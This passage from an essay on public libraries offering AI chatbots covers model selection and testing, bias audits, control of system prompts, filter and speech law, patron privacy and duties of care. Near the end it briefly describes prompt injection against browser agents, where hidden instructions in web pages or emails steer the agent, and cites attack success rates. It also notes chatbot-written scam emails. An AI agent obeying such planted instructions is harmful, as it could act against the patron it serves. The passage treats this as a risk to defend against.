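Refusal also achieves less than it seems to, because patrons can open ChatGPT on the library's computers unless the library blocks chatbot websites. *Investigating the “Feeling Rules” of Generative AI and Imagining Alternative Futures* (2025) describes how librarians with doubts about AI find it harder to avoid as suppliers build it into search tools that libraries already pay for. Marshall Breeding, another of the panellists, wants libraries to insist that such features remain optional.

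ALA treats a considered refusal of AI as a proper professional choice, but also holds that a library must provide an environment where people can use AI technologies. A library can satisfy both positions by letting people use commercial chatbots on its computers and teaching people about them, without buying one itself. A library with nobody to test a model or handle complaints would be right to do this. A moral objection among the staff is a weaker reason, because librarians lend many books they disapprove of.

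### From selecting books to selecting models

Few libraries have a procedure for choosing AI tools. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reports a spring survey of 327 American public library workers, in which 9% said their library had an AI policy and 21% said it was writing one. Most of the 29 people with a policy rated it "not at all useful" for evaluating AI tools. It helped them most in understanding what staff may do with AI, though not by much. Fifteen of the 29 named gaps, and 12 of those pointed to patrons' use of AI, which a library chatbot involves. Respondents may care about AI more than most library workers do, so the true share of libraries with a policy could be lower.

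Larger systems have made more progress. *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (Computers in Libraries, November 2026) examines policies from 16 public library systems. It calls their usual attitude "responsible innovation" but finds that they vary widely in how much risk they accept.

*IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI* (Cox and De Brasdefer, 2025), an international guide, offers questions to prompt discussion rather than a decision-making tool. Cox lists 14 questions, including whether the benefit justifies the cost compared with other solutions and whether anyone has defined who is responsible for the AI's errors. A library still has to decide which answers would lead it to reject an AI system.

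Libraries can build on their procedure for selecting books when they choose AI models. A librarian selecting books starts with a need in the collection, and one selecting a model should start with a purpose, such as helping people understand official letters. "Offering AI" is too vague a purpose to test a model against. The American Library Association (ALA) wants libraries to document a clear benefit and adequate safeguards before they adopt an AI tool. A library's review can also end in limited use, a pilot, a delay or a refusal.

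The library should next test the models, just as it would judge a book by reading it or its reviews. It should set the pass mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to excuse the model it already likes. The test also needs many questions, because a model that makes no serious mistakes on n typical questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty answers without a serious mistake are therefore consistent with an error rate of 6%. If Weber County's patrons held 16,100 AI sessions a year with one question in each, that rate would mean as many as 970 serious mistakes a year. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 questions with no serious mistakes.

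Marking 300 answers from each of three models at five minutes an answer takes 75 hours. Few branch libraries can spare that much time, but 20 libraries sharing the work would need less than four hours each. They could publish the marks, as reviewers do for books. Each library could also add questions about local rules or in the languages its patrons speak.

Libraries can use a supplier's documents to learn things that tests can't show. The first questions in Library Freedom Project's *Questions to Ask Vendors About AI* (2025) are whether the company built the tool itself and, if it relies on someone else's model, what it adds. The answers could help a library avoid paying a reseller that adds little more than its brand. ALA would also ask about training data, energy and water use, and how the library can disable AI features. McNeil suggests asking which standards a vendor means by "industry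 standard practices", and Breeding advises getting the answers in writing before signing. The Sally Ploof Hunter Library's *Artificial Intelligence Use and Risk Management Policy* requires a written evaluation with the purchase order or other request for authorisation.

The word "open" can mislead librarians choosing a model. Peter Musser, who runs library services at an education institute, told the ALA panel that truly open AI can be used for any purpose, understood, modified and shared. He thinks no large language model qualifies. Apertus comes close, since its data and code are published. Many open-weight models carry restrictions. Llama 3.1's licence includes an acceptable use policy, and the standard licence for Ministral 8B covers only research, so a library would have to ask about a commercial one.

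A trial in one branch can then show what patrons ask, which may differ from what the library tested. ALA recommends that staff record errors and have clear authority to reject what the AI produces. A trial should also have an end date. Otherwise it will become permanent before anyone has evaluated it, because some people have come to depend on it.

Libraries need to review AI models more often than books, which can go years between reviews. Onondaga County Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy for Staff* (2026) took effect in March and lists its next review for March 2031. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the board approved the policy. The board can presumably revise it sooner, but a review date five years away gives nobody a reason to. A sensible rule for a chatbot would be to repeat the tests whenever the version changes and at least twice a year.

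Libraries routinely discard outdated books, and they should decide in advance what would make them withdraw a model. They might withdraw one if a monthly sample of its answers contains two serious legal errors, or if the supplier changes its terms or stops answering the library's questions. The contract has to let the library end it early, and patrons need time to save their work.

### Does the model treat patrons equally?

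The ALA asks libraries to check AI tools for bias before adopting them and regularly afterwards. Human librarians have not always treated people equally. In a 2006 study of American libraries' online reference services, librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to questions signed with African American or Arab names than to questions signed with names that suggested white Christian or Jewish patrons.

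Two audits have looked for similar differences in language models. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three small open ones (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Ministral). *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) tested the same three open models and added questions that people ask in public libraries about how to print, sign and return a form, how to upload a CV and how to recover an email password.

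The researchers wrote emails to a librarian and signed them with invented names. They took first names from records of male and female babies and surnames from census data to suggest a sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups, which made 12 groups of equal size. The models answered each email in the role of a helpful librarian, producing 14,476 answers in the first audit and 15,000 in the second.

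The researchers then trained simple programs to predict the patron's sex or race from the most frequent words in the answer. They trained each program on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest. If a model writes to everyone the same way, the program's accuracy will be no better than chance, which is about 50% for sex and 16.7% for the six racial groups.

Neither audit found convincing evidence of different treatment by race. In the first, one program correctly guessed the patron's race from Llama's answers 18.6% of the time, slightly better than chance, but no particular word explained it. In the second, none of the 18 tests for race was statistically significant. The second audit did find a difference by sex in Llama's answers to university library questions, from which the best program identified the patron's sex about 56% of the time. The difference came from Llama's greeting,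 which was "Dear" and the patron's name in 66% of answers to women and 48% of answers to men. It did not appear in answers to public library questions. The first audit also reported minor stereotyping of women by one model.

The first audit also gave each patron a role, such as professor or undergraduate, and the models adjusted their formality and vocabulary to match. The researchers regard this as normal professional behaviour. Public libraries might want less of it, since patrons who write like professors shouldn't get better answers about housing than other patrons do.

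These results are reassuring about tone but are little evidence of quality, because the programs counted common words and did not check facts. If a model told one tenant that the notice period was 60 days and another that it was 90, the test might not distinguish the two answers. A model that gave everyone equally bad answers would also pass. The comparison with human librarians is loose because the 2006 study judged how complete and courteous the answers were.

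The patrons in both audits wrote formal English and revealed their identity only through a name, which might not affect a model's answers. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models that described African Americans favorably when race was mentioned openly still produced negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English. The second audit tested sex and race separately, so it could miss a problem that affects only Black women, for example. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and libraries choosing one today will mostly consider newer ones.

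A library could run a more useful test with our tenant's eviction notice by keeping the facts the same and varying the patron's name, dialect and fluency in English. A housing adviser could then mark the answers without seeing the questions. If people who write less fluently get much worse advice, even 20 versions would be enough to detect it.

### Who controls an answer

Suppose the tenant asks whether they can legally stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. Several organisations have already influenced the model's answer.

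| Where control lies | Who decides | What a patron can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Little for closed models; the data for a few open ones |
| Provider's usage policy | The company that hosts the model | The published policy |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the interface | Nothing |
| Filters | The host, the library or both | A refusal, often without a reason |
| Library rules | The library's board | The published policy |

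When a tenant asks a library's AI model about rent, the model's training determines what it knows and how readily it discusses legal questions. The provider may forbid personalised legal advice without a lawyer. The system prompt might include an instruction to give general information and the legal aid office's number. A filter might block the message because the tenant quoted a threat from the landlord. The library may also have its own rule. ALA advises libraries to give patrons examples of poor uses for AI, such as legal and medical advice. If the tenant gets a refusal, neither they nor the librarian may be able to tell which of these caused it.

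A library has the most control over the system prompt and its own rules. If it runs an open model itself, it also controls the filters and doesn't need an outside host, but it must still follow the model's licence. Few libraries have the engineers and computing power to change a model's training.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's answers. *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026) examines how people who want libraries to remove books use chatbots to judge them. Stroshane instead asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of *All Boys Aren't Blue*, a memoir that would-be censors have often targeted, and points out that the prompt shapes the chatbot's judgement. A system prompt shapes every conversation in the same way, without the patron knowing. An instruction to "avoid controversial material" might make a model evasive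 about the memoir, contraception and a local election.

### Removing a book and editing a prompt

When somebody objects to a library book, the usual procedure is slow and leaves records. The person fills in a form, a committee reads the book and decides, and either side can often appeal to the board at a public meeting. If the library removes the book, readers can see that it has gone from the catalogue, find another copy, and judge whether the complaint was fair.

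One employee can change a system prompt in a minute. Patrons may notice a book missing from a shelf, but they have no earlier answer to compare with the one the model gives them. A patron who gets a vague reply about abortion may conclude that the model doesn't know much, and so never appeal the decision to restrict it.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said it would publish its prompts from then on. People noticed because the change was so clumsy. A prompt that only made the model less forthcoming about one subject might have gone unnoticed for months.

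Libraries can publish the full text of their prompts with the date of each change, require a second person to approve changes, and let patrons challenge a prompt with the same form they use to challenge books. Before and after each change, staff could put the same 40 questions to the model, including requests for the best case on each side of a few local disputes. The library will then find out before its patrons do if the model has stopped giving both sides. Publishing a filter's exact rules may help people get round it, but a prompt about reading letters and finding legal aid contains little that needs to be kept secret.

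In many states, a prompt that a library wrote would probably be a public record that a journalist could request. A hosted model's prompt belongs to the company and would be harder to get. Residents of Weber County, for example, can't tell whether a question about sexual health counts as appropriate under BrAIny's guardrails. The county could make this clear by posting the guardrails on its website.

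### Filters and the Supreme Court

American law on library filters predates chatbots. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires libraries that take certain federal grants or E-Rate discounts on internet service to filter their internet computers. The filters must block obscene images and child sexual abuse images for everyone, and images harmful to minors when a minor is using the computer. Staff may turn the filter off for an adult who has a lawful purpose.

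The act covers only visual material, so it doesn't require a library to filter a chatbot's written answers. It does matter for image and video generators, such as those in the Public AI Libraries pilot. Ordinary filters mostly block known websites and may not detect an image that a model has just made on a permitted site. A library could block the generator for minors or rely on the company's safeguards, but it is unclear whether those safeguards would satisfy the act. Libraries also have a separate duty to protect children from other harms, which the act barely defines.

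The American Library Association challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). No single opinion had a majority. Four justices reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to collect and may exclude pornography from their computers as they do from their shelves. Two others agreed with the result partly because an adult could easily ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter.

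The four justices' view would give a library wide freedom to choose one model over another. The other two votes fit a chatbot less well, because a librarian can't turn off restrictions that a company has built into a hosted model. A patron would struggle to sue over those restrictions, since the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies. A patron would have a better case if a public library's own system prompt blocked lawful subjects for adults and staff had no way to lift the block.

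### Is the library speaking?

A later case, *Little v. Llano County*, makes such a lawsuit much harder in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Officials in a Texas county removed 17 books from its libraries, including some on race and gender identity, and some patrons sued to get them back. In May 2025 the federal appeals court for the three states ruled against the patrons 10 to 7. The majority held that the right to receive information doesn't let patrons force a library to keep a book, since they can still buy or borrow it elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

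Some of the judges, though not a majority, went further and concluded that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech. The First Amendment doesn't require governments to be neutral in their own speech, so on this view a library could drop books because it dislikes the opinions in them. In 2024, another federal appeals court had rejected a similar argument about school libraries in Iowa.

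In the three southern states, a patron's legal challenge would therefore probably fail if the library withdrew a model because officials disliked its politics. The court's point that patrons can find a book elsewhere applies even more easily to chatbots, since several are free. It is less convincing for someone who has only the library's computers, or who chose BrAIny because no company would see the conversation.

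It is harder to say whether the model's answers are the government's speech too. When Boston refused to fly a Christian flag outside its city hall, the Supreme Court (2022) considered the history of the practice, whom the public would think was speaking and how far the city had shaped the message. It held that the flags were not the city's speech because Boston had exercised almost no control over them. A library that offers an ordinary chatbot has no control over individual answers either, but it has much more if it writes a long prompt telling the model what to say about a local tax, and patrons may well think the library is speaking.

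A library that used this defence would be claiming the answers as its own speech, so it could hardly tell our tenant that a wrong deadline was purely the model's doing. No court appears to have decided whether choosing a model, writing its prompt or generating its answers counts as government speech, or whether a patron can challenge a refusal. Until one does, a library would do well to write rules it could defend as neutral, even if the law doesn't require neutrality.

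### Political rules for AI that governments buy

The federal government has begun to set political conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that give truthful answers and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

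The order governs federal agencies, so it doesn't bind a county library. It could still affect one if companies changed the models they sell to everyone, although they could instead make a separate version for the government. Congress could go further and attach a similar condition to library grants, as it did with filters. The 2003 ruling would give such a condition only limited support, because the Constitution strongly protects political opinions, unlike obscene images, which it doesn't protect at all.

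Such a condition could also put a library in conflict with its own profession. ALA counts diversity, equity and inclusion among its core values and wants libraries to look for bias against marginalised communities. A prompt asking the model to represent those communities fairly might satisfy ALA but seem like dogma to a federal official. Both sides say they want unbiased answers, so if a contract requires them without defining a test, the funder decides what counts as unbiased.

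State law offers patrons little help so far. Since January 2026, a Texas law has prohibited developing or deploying AI with the sole intent of impairing people's constitutional rights. Even if the law covers county libraries, officials who told a chatbot to play down one party's views could say that they also wanted to avoid controversy, so impairing rights was not their sole intent. The disclosure rule in the federal order is more useful. A library of any political leaning could require the same disclosure from its supplier and publish its own prompt alongside the company's.

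## Reader privacy and records of conversations

A library should publish the instructions it gives a chatbot but keep patrons' conversations with it private. Librarians already keep borrowing records private, because people who suspect that somebody is watching may avoid books about divorce, illness or unpopular politics. According to the American Library Association's *Privacy*, users who fear for their privacy "lose the freedom to explore ideas". A conversation usually reveals more than a borrowing record does. Someone who borrows a tenants' handbook may have a housing problem, but a tenant's conversation with a chatbot might give the landlord's name, the address, the rent and perhaps an admission of two missed payments.

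### What state laws protect

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data privacy (WJLTA, *The Freedom to Inquire*, 2025), so the confidentiality of library records depends mainly on the states. In May 2026, the EveryLibrary Institute, a nonprofit that studies library policy, released *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by Daignault, Lim and Ferri (Price, *New Report From EveryLibrary Institute*, 2026). The report surveys the law in every state as of December 2025. Forty-eight states have a statute on library records, while Kentucky and Hawaii have only nonbinding official opinions.

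Most of the statutes protect records that link an identifiable person to particular materials or services. A library may usually release them with the patron's written consent or when a court requires it. The protection for patrons in legal disputes varies by jurisdiction. Pennsylvania allows release only under a court order in a criminal case, so a landlord's lawyer couldn't get a tenant's records from the library for an eviction hearing. In South Carolina a judge in a civil case can order release for good cause, and in New York a subpoena is enough. The District of Columbia requires the library to notify the patron within two working days of a subpoena, and the patron can then ask a court to keep the records confidential.

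Judges can also reject a request as too broad. In a 2010 Florida lawsuit over a road accident, the defendants asked for a list of the books on brain injuries that the plaintiff's family had borrowed. The court blocked the request because it went "too far afield". A chatbot transcript might be harder to protect, since the family could have described the plaintiff's symptoms in it.

Parents' access to their children's library records also varies by state. New Hampshire has given parents access to all of these records since January 2026. Vermont does so only for children under 12, and New Jersey only if the child asks. If a transcript counts as a library record, a parent could see a 15-year-old's questions about sexuality in New Hampshire but not in New Jersey.

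### Whether a conversation is a library record

Whether library privacy law protects a reader's conversations with an AI depends on the wording of the statute and on who runs the model. Arkansas protects "computer database searches". Daignault and colleagues think this would cover an AI program that a library runs to help people find books, but not ChatGPT. California's law is broader and includes "information requests, or inquiries", which might cover questions to an outside company's model. In 1997, a New York court refused an employer's request for the identification numbers of employees who had used a library system's internet service at work. Daignault and colleagues infer that conversations with an AI service run by a New York library system would probably be private too. These are lawyers' readings of old statutes, and none of the court cases in the survey involves a chatbot.

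The protection is weakest when an outside company holds the conversation. Vermont's law covers research questions that patrons ask a library, but it leaves an AI company free to share its own copy unless the library's contract forbids it. Missouri forbids contractors that maintain library records from disclosing them. Michigan goes further and treats anyone who works for a library under a written contract as the library's agent, bound by the same rule as the library. A Michigan library that signs a contract with an AI company therefore probably gives patrons more protection than one that tells them to open their own accounts.

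Most states have no such rule for contractors. A company could also argue that patrons consented to disclosure when they accepted its terms, a risk the survey raises for several states. The penalties would rarely deter a large company. Colorado's, for example, is a fine of up to $300 that applies only to library officials, employees and volunteers.

A library's rules can accidentally weaken its patrons' confidentiality. In 2014 Alabama's attorney general concluded that confidentiality did not cover a patron who had bypassed the library's filter to view child sexual abuse images, partly because the patron had broken the internet policy. Daignault and colleagues worry that the same reasoning could extend to AI conversations that break a library's rules. Although that would be a long way from the original case, libraries have reason to phrase "don't rely on this for legal advice" as a warning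 rather than a prohibition, so that a tenant who asks about a notice doesn't break a rule.

### Where the text goes

The table shows what happens to the tenant's text under three designs. Its example of a commercial supplier's terms comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A library should check the current terms before signing.

| | Patron's own ChatGPT account | Library's page, connected to OpenAI | Model on the library's machine |
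|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the text | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the library if it keeps logs | The library, unless the design prevents it |
| How long it lasts | Until the patron deletes it, then up to 30 days | Normally up to 30 days at OpenAI, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement | As long as the library decides |
| Use in training | Yes, unless the patron opts out | Not by default | Only if the library chooses |
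| Who answers a subpoena | OpenAI | OpenAI and the library, each for what it holds | The library |

In all three designs, the landlord's lawyer may also be able to demand a copy from the tenant, and library law does not prevent that.

A shared account on a library computer combines features of the first two columns, because the library controls the settings but the company holds the conversations. In Utah, Provo City Library's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy*, approved by its board in July 2026, commits staff to clearing data from public AI stations regularly, as far as they can. Clearing a computer keeps the next patron from seeing a conversation but doesn't remove the copy on the company's servers. Like Metagov's terms, the policy tells patrons not to enter sensitive personal information.

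When a library offers AI through its own web page, the AI company sees the library's account instead of the patron's. This keeps a patron anonymous when they ask how to format a CV, but not when they paste in a landlord's notice with their name and address on it. Software can remove those details before the text leaves the library. The landlord would still recognise the notice from the rent and the dates, so removing names protects the tenant better from strangers than from the landlord.

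With a local model such as BrAIny, the library holds the only copy of a conversation outside the patron's hands. Utah law protects records of publicly funded libraries that identify a patron, alone or combined with other records, and would probably cover BrAIny's saved conversations. A court there can order disclosure only if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the interest in privacy. But the state legislature can also subpoena library records, which Daignault and colleagues consider a particular danger while libraries are the subject of partisan conflict.

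### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI models, and other publishers later joined. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

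For the next four months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users deleted. The order applied to free and paid personal accounts, small-team accounts and most developers who used OpenAI's programming interface. It also covered temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. It did not affect the company's Enterprise and Edu products, or developers with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI did not store. A library's choice of contract would therefore have determined whether OpenAI kept its patrons' deleted conversations.

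The two sides agreed that, from 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this material.

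The publishers also obtained a sample of ordinary chats. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. It then proposed to search those itself and hand over only the chats involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judge relied on the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. He also distinguished the chats from secretly wiretapped conversations, because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

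The publishers had a fair point, because a company that runs the search controls what its opponents find. But the users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI holds tens of billions of chats. If the total were 20 billion, the sample would include one chat in every thousand. A library whose patrons had held 16,100 conversations on ordinary accounts could then expect about 16 of them to be in the sample.

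OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the retention order by proposing an "AI privilege", similar to the protection for what people tell a lawyer or doctor. Library confidentiality is weaker than such a privilege. A Washington State court held that the state's library law creates no privilege against court orders. An AI privilege would help our tenant, but it might also help AI companies withhold evidence about their own products.

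*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to punish it for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. The accusation includes deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Librarians would normally consider deletion good practice, but it can look like a cover-up once a lawsuit has begun. A library should therefore set a deletion schedule and be ready to suspend it for records relevant to an actual dispute.

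### Chats for sale

Character.AI, whose users hold long conversations with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its data up for sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. In *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, Constantin (2026) reports that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The data included the chats along with users' profiles and internet addresses.

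Character.AI's privacy policy had said that it did not sell users' personal information for money. The attorneys general argued that the proposed deal would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The first bidder Character.AI disclosed was a company backed by an investment firm and formed one day before it was selected. A bankruptcy judge approved it as the lead bidder on 24 November, a week before the scheduled auction.

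An earlier case suggests that objections alone may not stop such a sale. In *Chrome Holding Co.*, the bankruptcy judge approved the sale of customer data from the genetic testing company 23andMe, although more than 30 states had initially opposed it and five still did at the end.

A county library is unlikely to sell its patrons' conversations, but its AI supplier might have to. The risk is greatest with a young company that stores everything, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports Character.AI did. South Korea's proposed data dividend, which would pay people to share such records, is further evidence that they have market value.

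### Deleting records and watching for harm

A library that deletes every conversation immediately can't find out later that a patron was in danger or that the chatbot gave harmful advice. Companies keep and scan conversations partly to catch such cases, but scanning itself creates sensitive records. Character.AI had assigned risk scores to users whose conversations it flagged, and the proposed sale included those scores. A list of people whom software has flagged as suicidal is more dangerous in the wrong hands than the raw chats, because nobody has to read millions of messages to find those people.

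Scanning also flags many people who are in no danger. Suppose one in a thousand of Weber County's estimated 16,100 AI sessions involves a serious risk, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would raise about 14 correct alarms a year and 320 false ones. If every alarm sent staff a named transcript, they would read the private conversations of 23 harmless patrons for each one who needed help. If an alarm only put a helpline number on the screen, a false one would briefly irritate the patron.

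A library can build the second kind of check without knowing who the patron is. Software examines the message while the model is answering, shows the helpline and suggests speaking to a librarian, then discards the text. It can't call anyone or notice a decline over several weeks. Librarians have mostly accepted the same limits with books, since they don't track a patron's reading over months for worrying signs. The library could still keep a monthly count of alarms, but recording exact times would be unwise because in a small branch they might identify one person.

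Deleting a conversation also removes the evidence when a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline. The tenant should be able to print or download the conversation before it is deleted. The library can keep the date, the model version and the system prompt, which would help an investigator reproduce the mistake without revealing who asked.

### What each remedy can do

Deleting conversations quickly protects patrons from more dangers than other safeguards do, because nobody can subpoena, sell or steal text that no longer exists. A library with 16,100 sessions a year holds about 1,300 conversations at a time if it deletes them after 30 days, and 80,500 after five years if it never deletes them. But patrons may lose conversations they still need, since an eviction case, for example, can last longer than a month. A library could delete conversations when the patron signs out, unless the patron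 chooses to save them.

Contracts matter most when a library uses a hosted model. WJLTA's *Protecting Privacy in Libraries as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026) calls them a key way to restrict AI use while the law is uncertain, but warns that suppliers' agreements often don't disclose whether the supplier trains models on the data. The American Library Association wants contracts to make user data the library's property, allow audits and forbid sharing without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that contracts should cover what happens if a court demands the records.

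A company's promise about future conduct protects readers only if the company can keep it. A court order can override the promise, and a bankrupt supplier may have sold the data before the library can enforce anything. Zero retention is a better term to negotiate because the company carries it out every day and so has little data left to hand over or sell. The library still needs an audit or other evidence that the company does what it agreed to.

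When a library runs a model on its own machine, no outside company receives the conversations, which is why OCUL recommends open-weight models to library workers who worry about privacy. But the library can still store the conversations itself. Louisiana lets libraries give police electronic files that may help identify who committed a crime on the premises, and Daignault and colleagues warn that this could include stored chatbot transcripts. A library that runs its own model therefore needs a deletion schedule as much as one that rents a model.

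Local models are also weaker, so the tenant may get less accurate answers in exchange for privacy. A library that can afford both kinds could let patrons choose before they type anything, and tell them in one sentence on the screen where their words will go and when the library will delete them.

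## Duties of care toward children, people in crisis and the wider public

A library that deletes conversations can't later find the patrons a chatbot misled, so its safeguards have to work before or during a conversation. How much the library owes those patrons depends on how far it has vouched for the model. A patron who opens ChatGPT on a library computer has chosen it as they might choose any other website, but one who uses a chatbot that carries the library's name can reasonably assume that the library has checked it. A library that writes the system prompt or runs the model has also shaped the answers.

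Public AI access can go wrong in four ways. A patron may get bad advice, the conversation itself may harm a child or someone in crisis, a patron may use the model to harm somebody else, or an agent acting for a patron may do something the patron didn't want.

### Wrong advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper about testing medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

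In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical cases and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

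The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the cases directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people then left it out of their answers. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right, and people had trouble telling which. In one extreme case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and one was advised to seek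 emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Those models are now old, and people may try harder when the illness is their own. But the study shows a weakness in the obvious way for a library to test a model. Staff who type in 300 complete, well-written questions will get a result closer to the 94.9% than to the 34.5%. Simulated patients don't solve the problem, because Bean and colleagues tried them too and the results only weakly matched those of real people. The study also suggests that a library could do better than a chatbot on a phone, because librarians learn to draw out what a person needs to know. A librarian who asks a tenant for the date on the notice supplies the detail the model was missing.

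A library shouldn't choose or reject a model because of a single published error rate. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of problems suitable for home care. The first figure comes from only four test cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). In the same paper, six newer models given those four cases missed the emergency in 16.7% to 50% of their answers, depending on the format of the question.

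AI legal tools make mistakes even when they search real case law. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that research tools sold to lawyers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Lawyers have the training to catch such errors, but someone without it who is wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, and so may never discover the mistake.

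### Children and people in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, and if each session came from a different person, Weber County's estimated 16,100 AI sessions a year would include about 24 such conversations. The true number could be higher because BrAIny is private, or lower because few people want to discuss suicide in a public room.

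OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases and graded its own model, these figures don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The improvement does show that developers can make this behaviour considerably better by training for it, and a library choosing a small open model should find out whether its developer has done this.

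The best-known cases involving children concern long relationships with a chatbot. Two families sued Character.AI and Google after their teenage children used Character.AI's characters extensively and died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle both cases in January 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). A teenager would find it hard to form such a relationship at a library terminal with one-hour sessions and no memory of earlier conversations. A library service that saves conversations and is available at home every night is much closer to the products in those lawsuits.

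### Misuse and agents

Chatbots can help people deceive others. In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, sent scam emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked a link. The test didn't include emails written by people, so it can't show how much difference the chatbots made. Chatbots do make such messages cheap to produce, and a scammer who sends 10,000 needs far fewer than 11% of recipients to respond.

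A library adds little to this danger if it offers a model that anyone can already download or use for free, but it adds more if it gives anonymous visitors a frontier model with abilities the developer normally restricts.

Agents are riskier than chatbots because they act before anyone has checked the result. A chatbot that misreads a benefits form gives the patron a bad draft, while an agent signed in to the patron's account might submit it. Strangers can also hide instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such attacks succeeded in 23.6% of tests of its browser agent without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November it reported about 1% for a newer model in a different test. That rate is much lower, but still high for an agent that can reach someone's bank account.

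The developer, the library and the patron can each prevent some of these harms.

| Risk | Developer | Library | Patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Trains the model to ask for missing facts and admit doubt | Supplies current sources and a person to ask | Gives the full facts and checks before acting |
| Harm to children or people in crisis | Trains and tests the model on such conversations | Sets protections for minors and puts a helpline on the screen | Turns to a person; parents supervise use at home |
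| Misuse against others | Trains the model to refuse and looks for patterns of abuse | Sets rules of use and filters any model it hosts | Follows the rules and reports abuse |
| Agents | Makes the agent resist hidden instructions and ask before acting | Turns off access to accounts by default | Reads each action before approving it and signs out |

For children and people in crisis, the patron's own judgment is the weakest safeguard, because the people who most need help are often the least able to tell whether it is sound. A library can't meet its duty of care by printing "check important information" under an AI's answer.

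### Chatbot laws for minors

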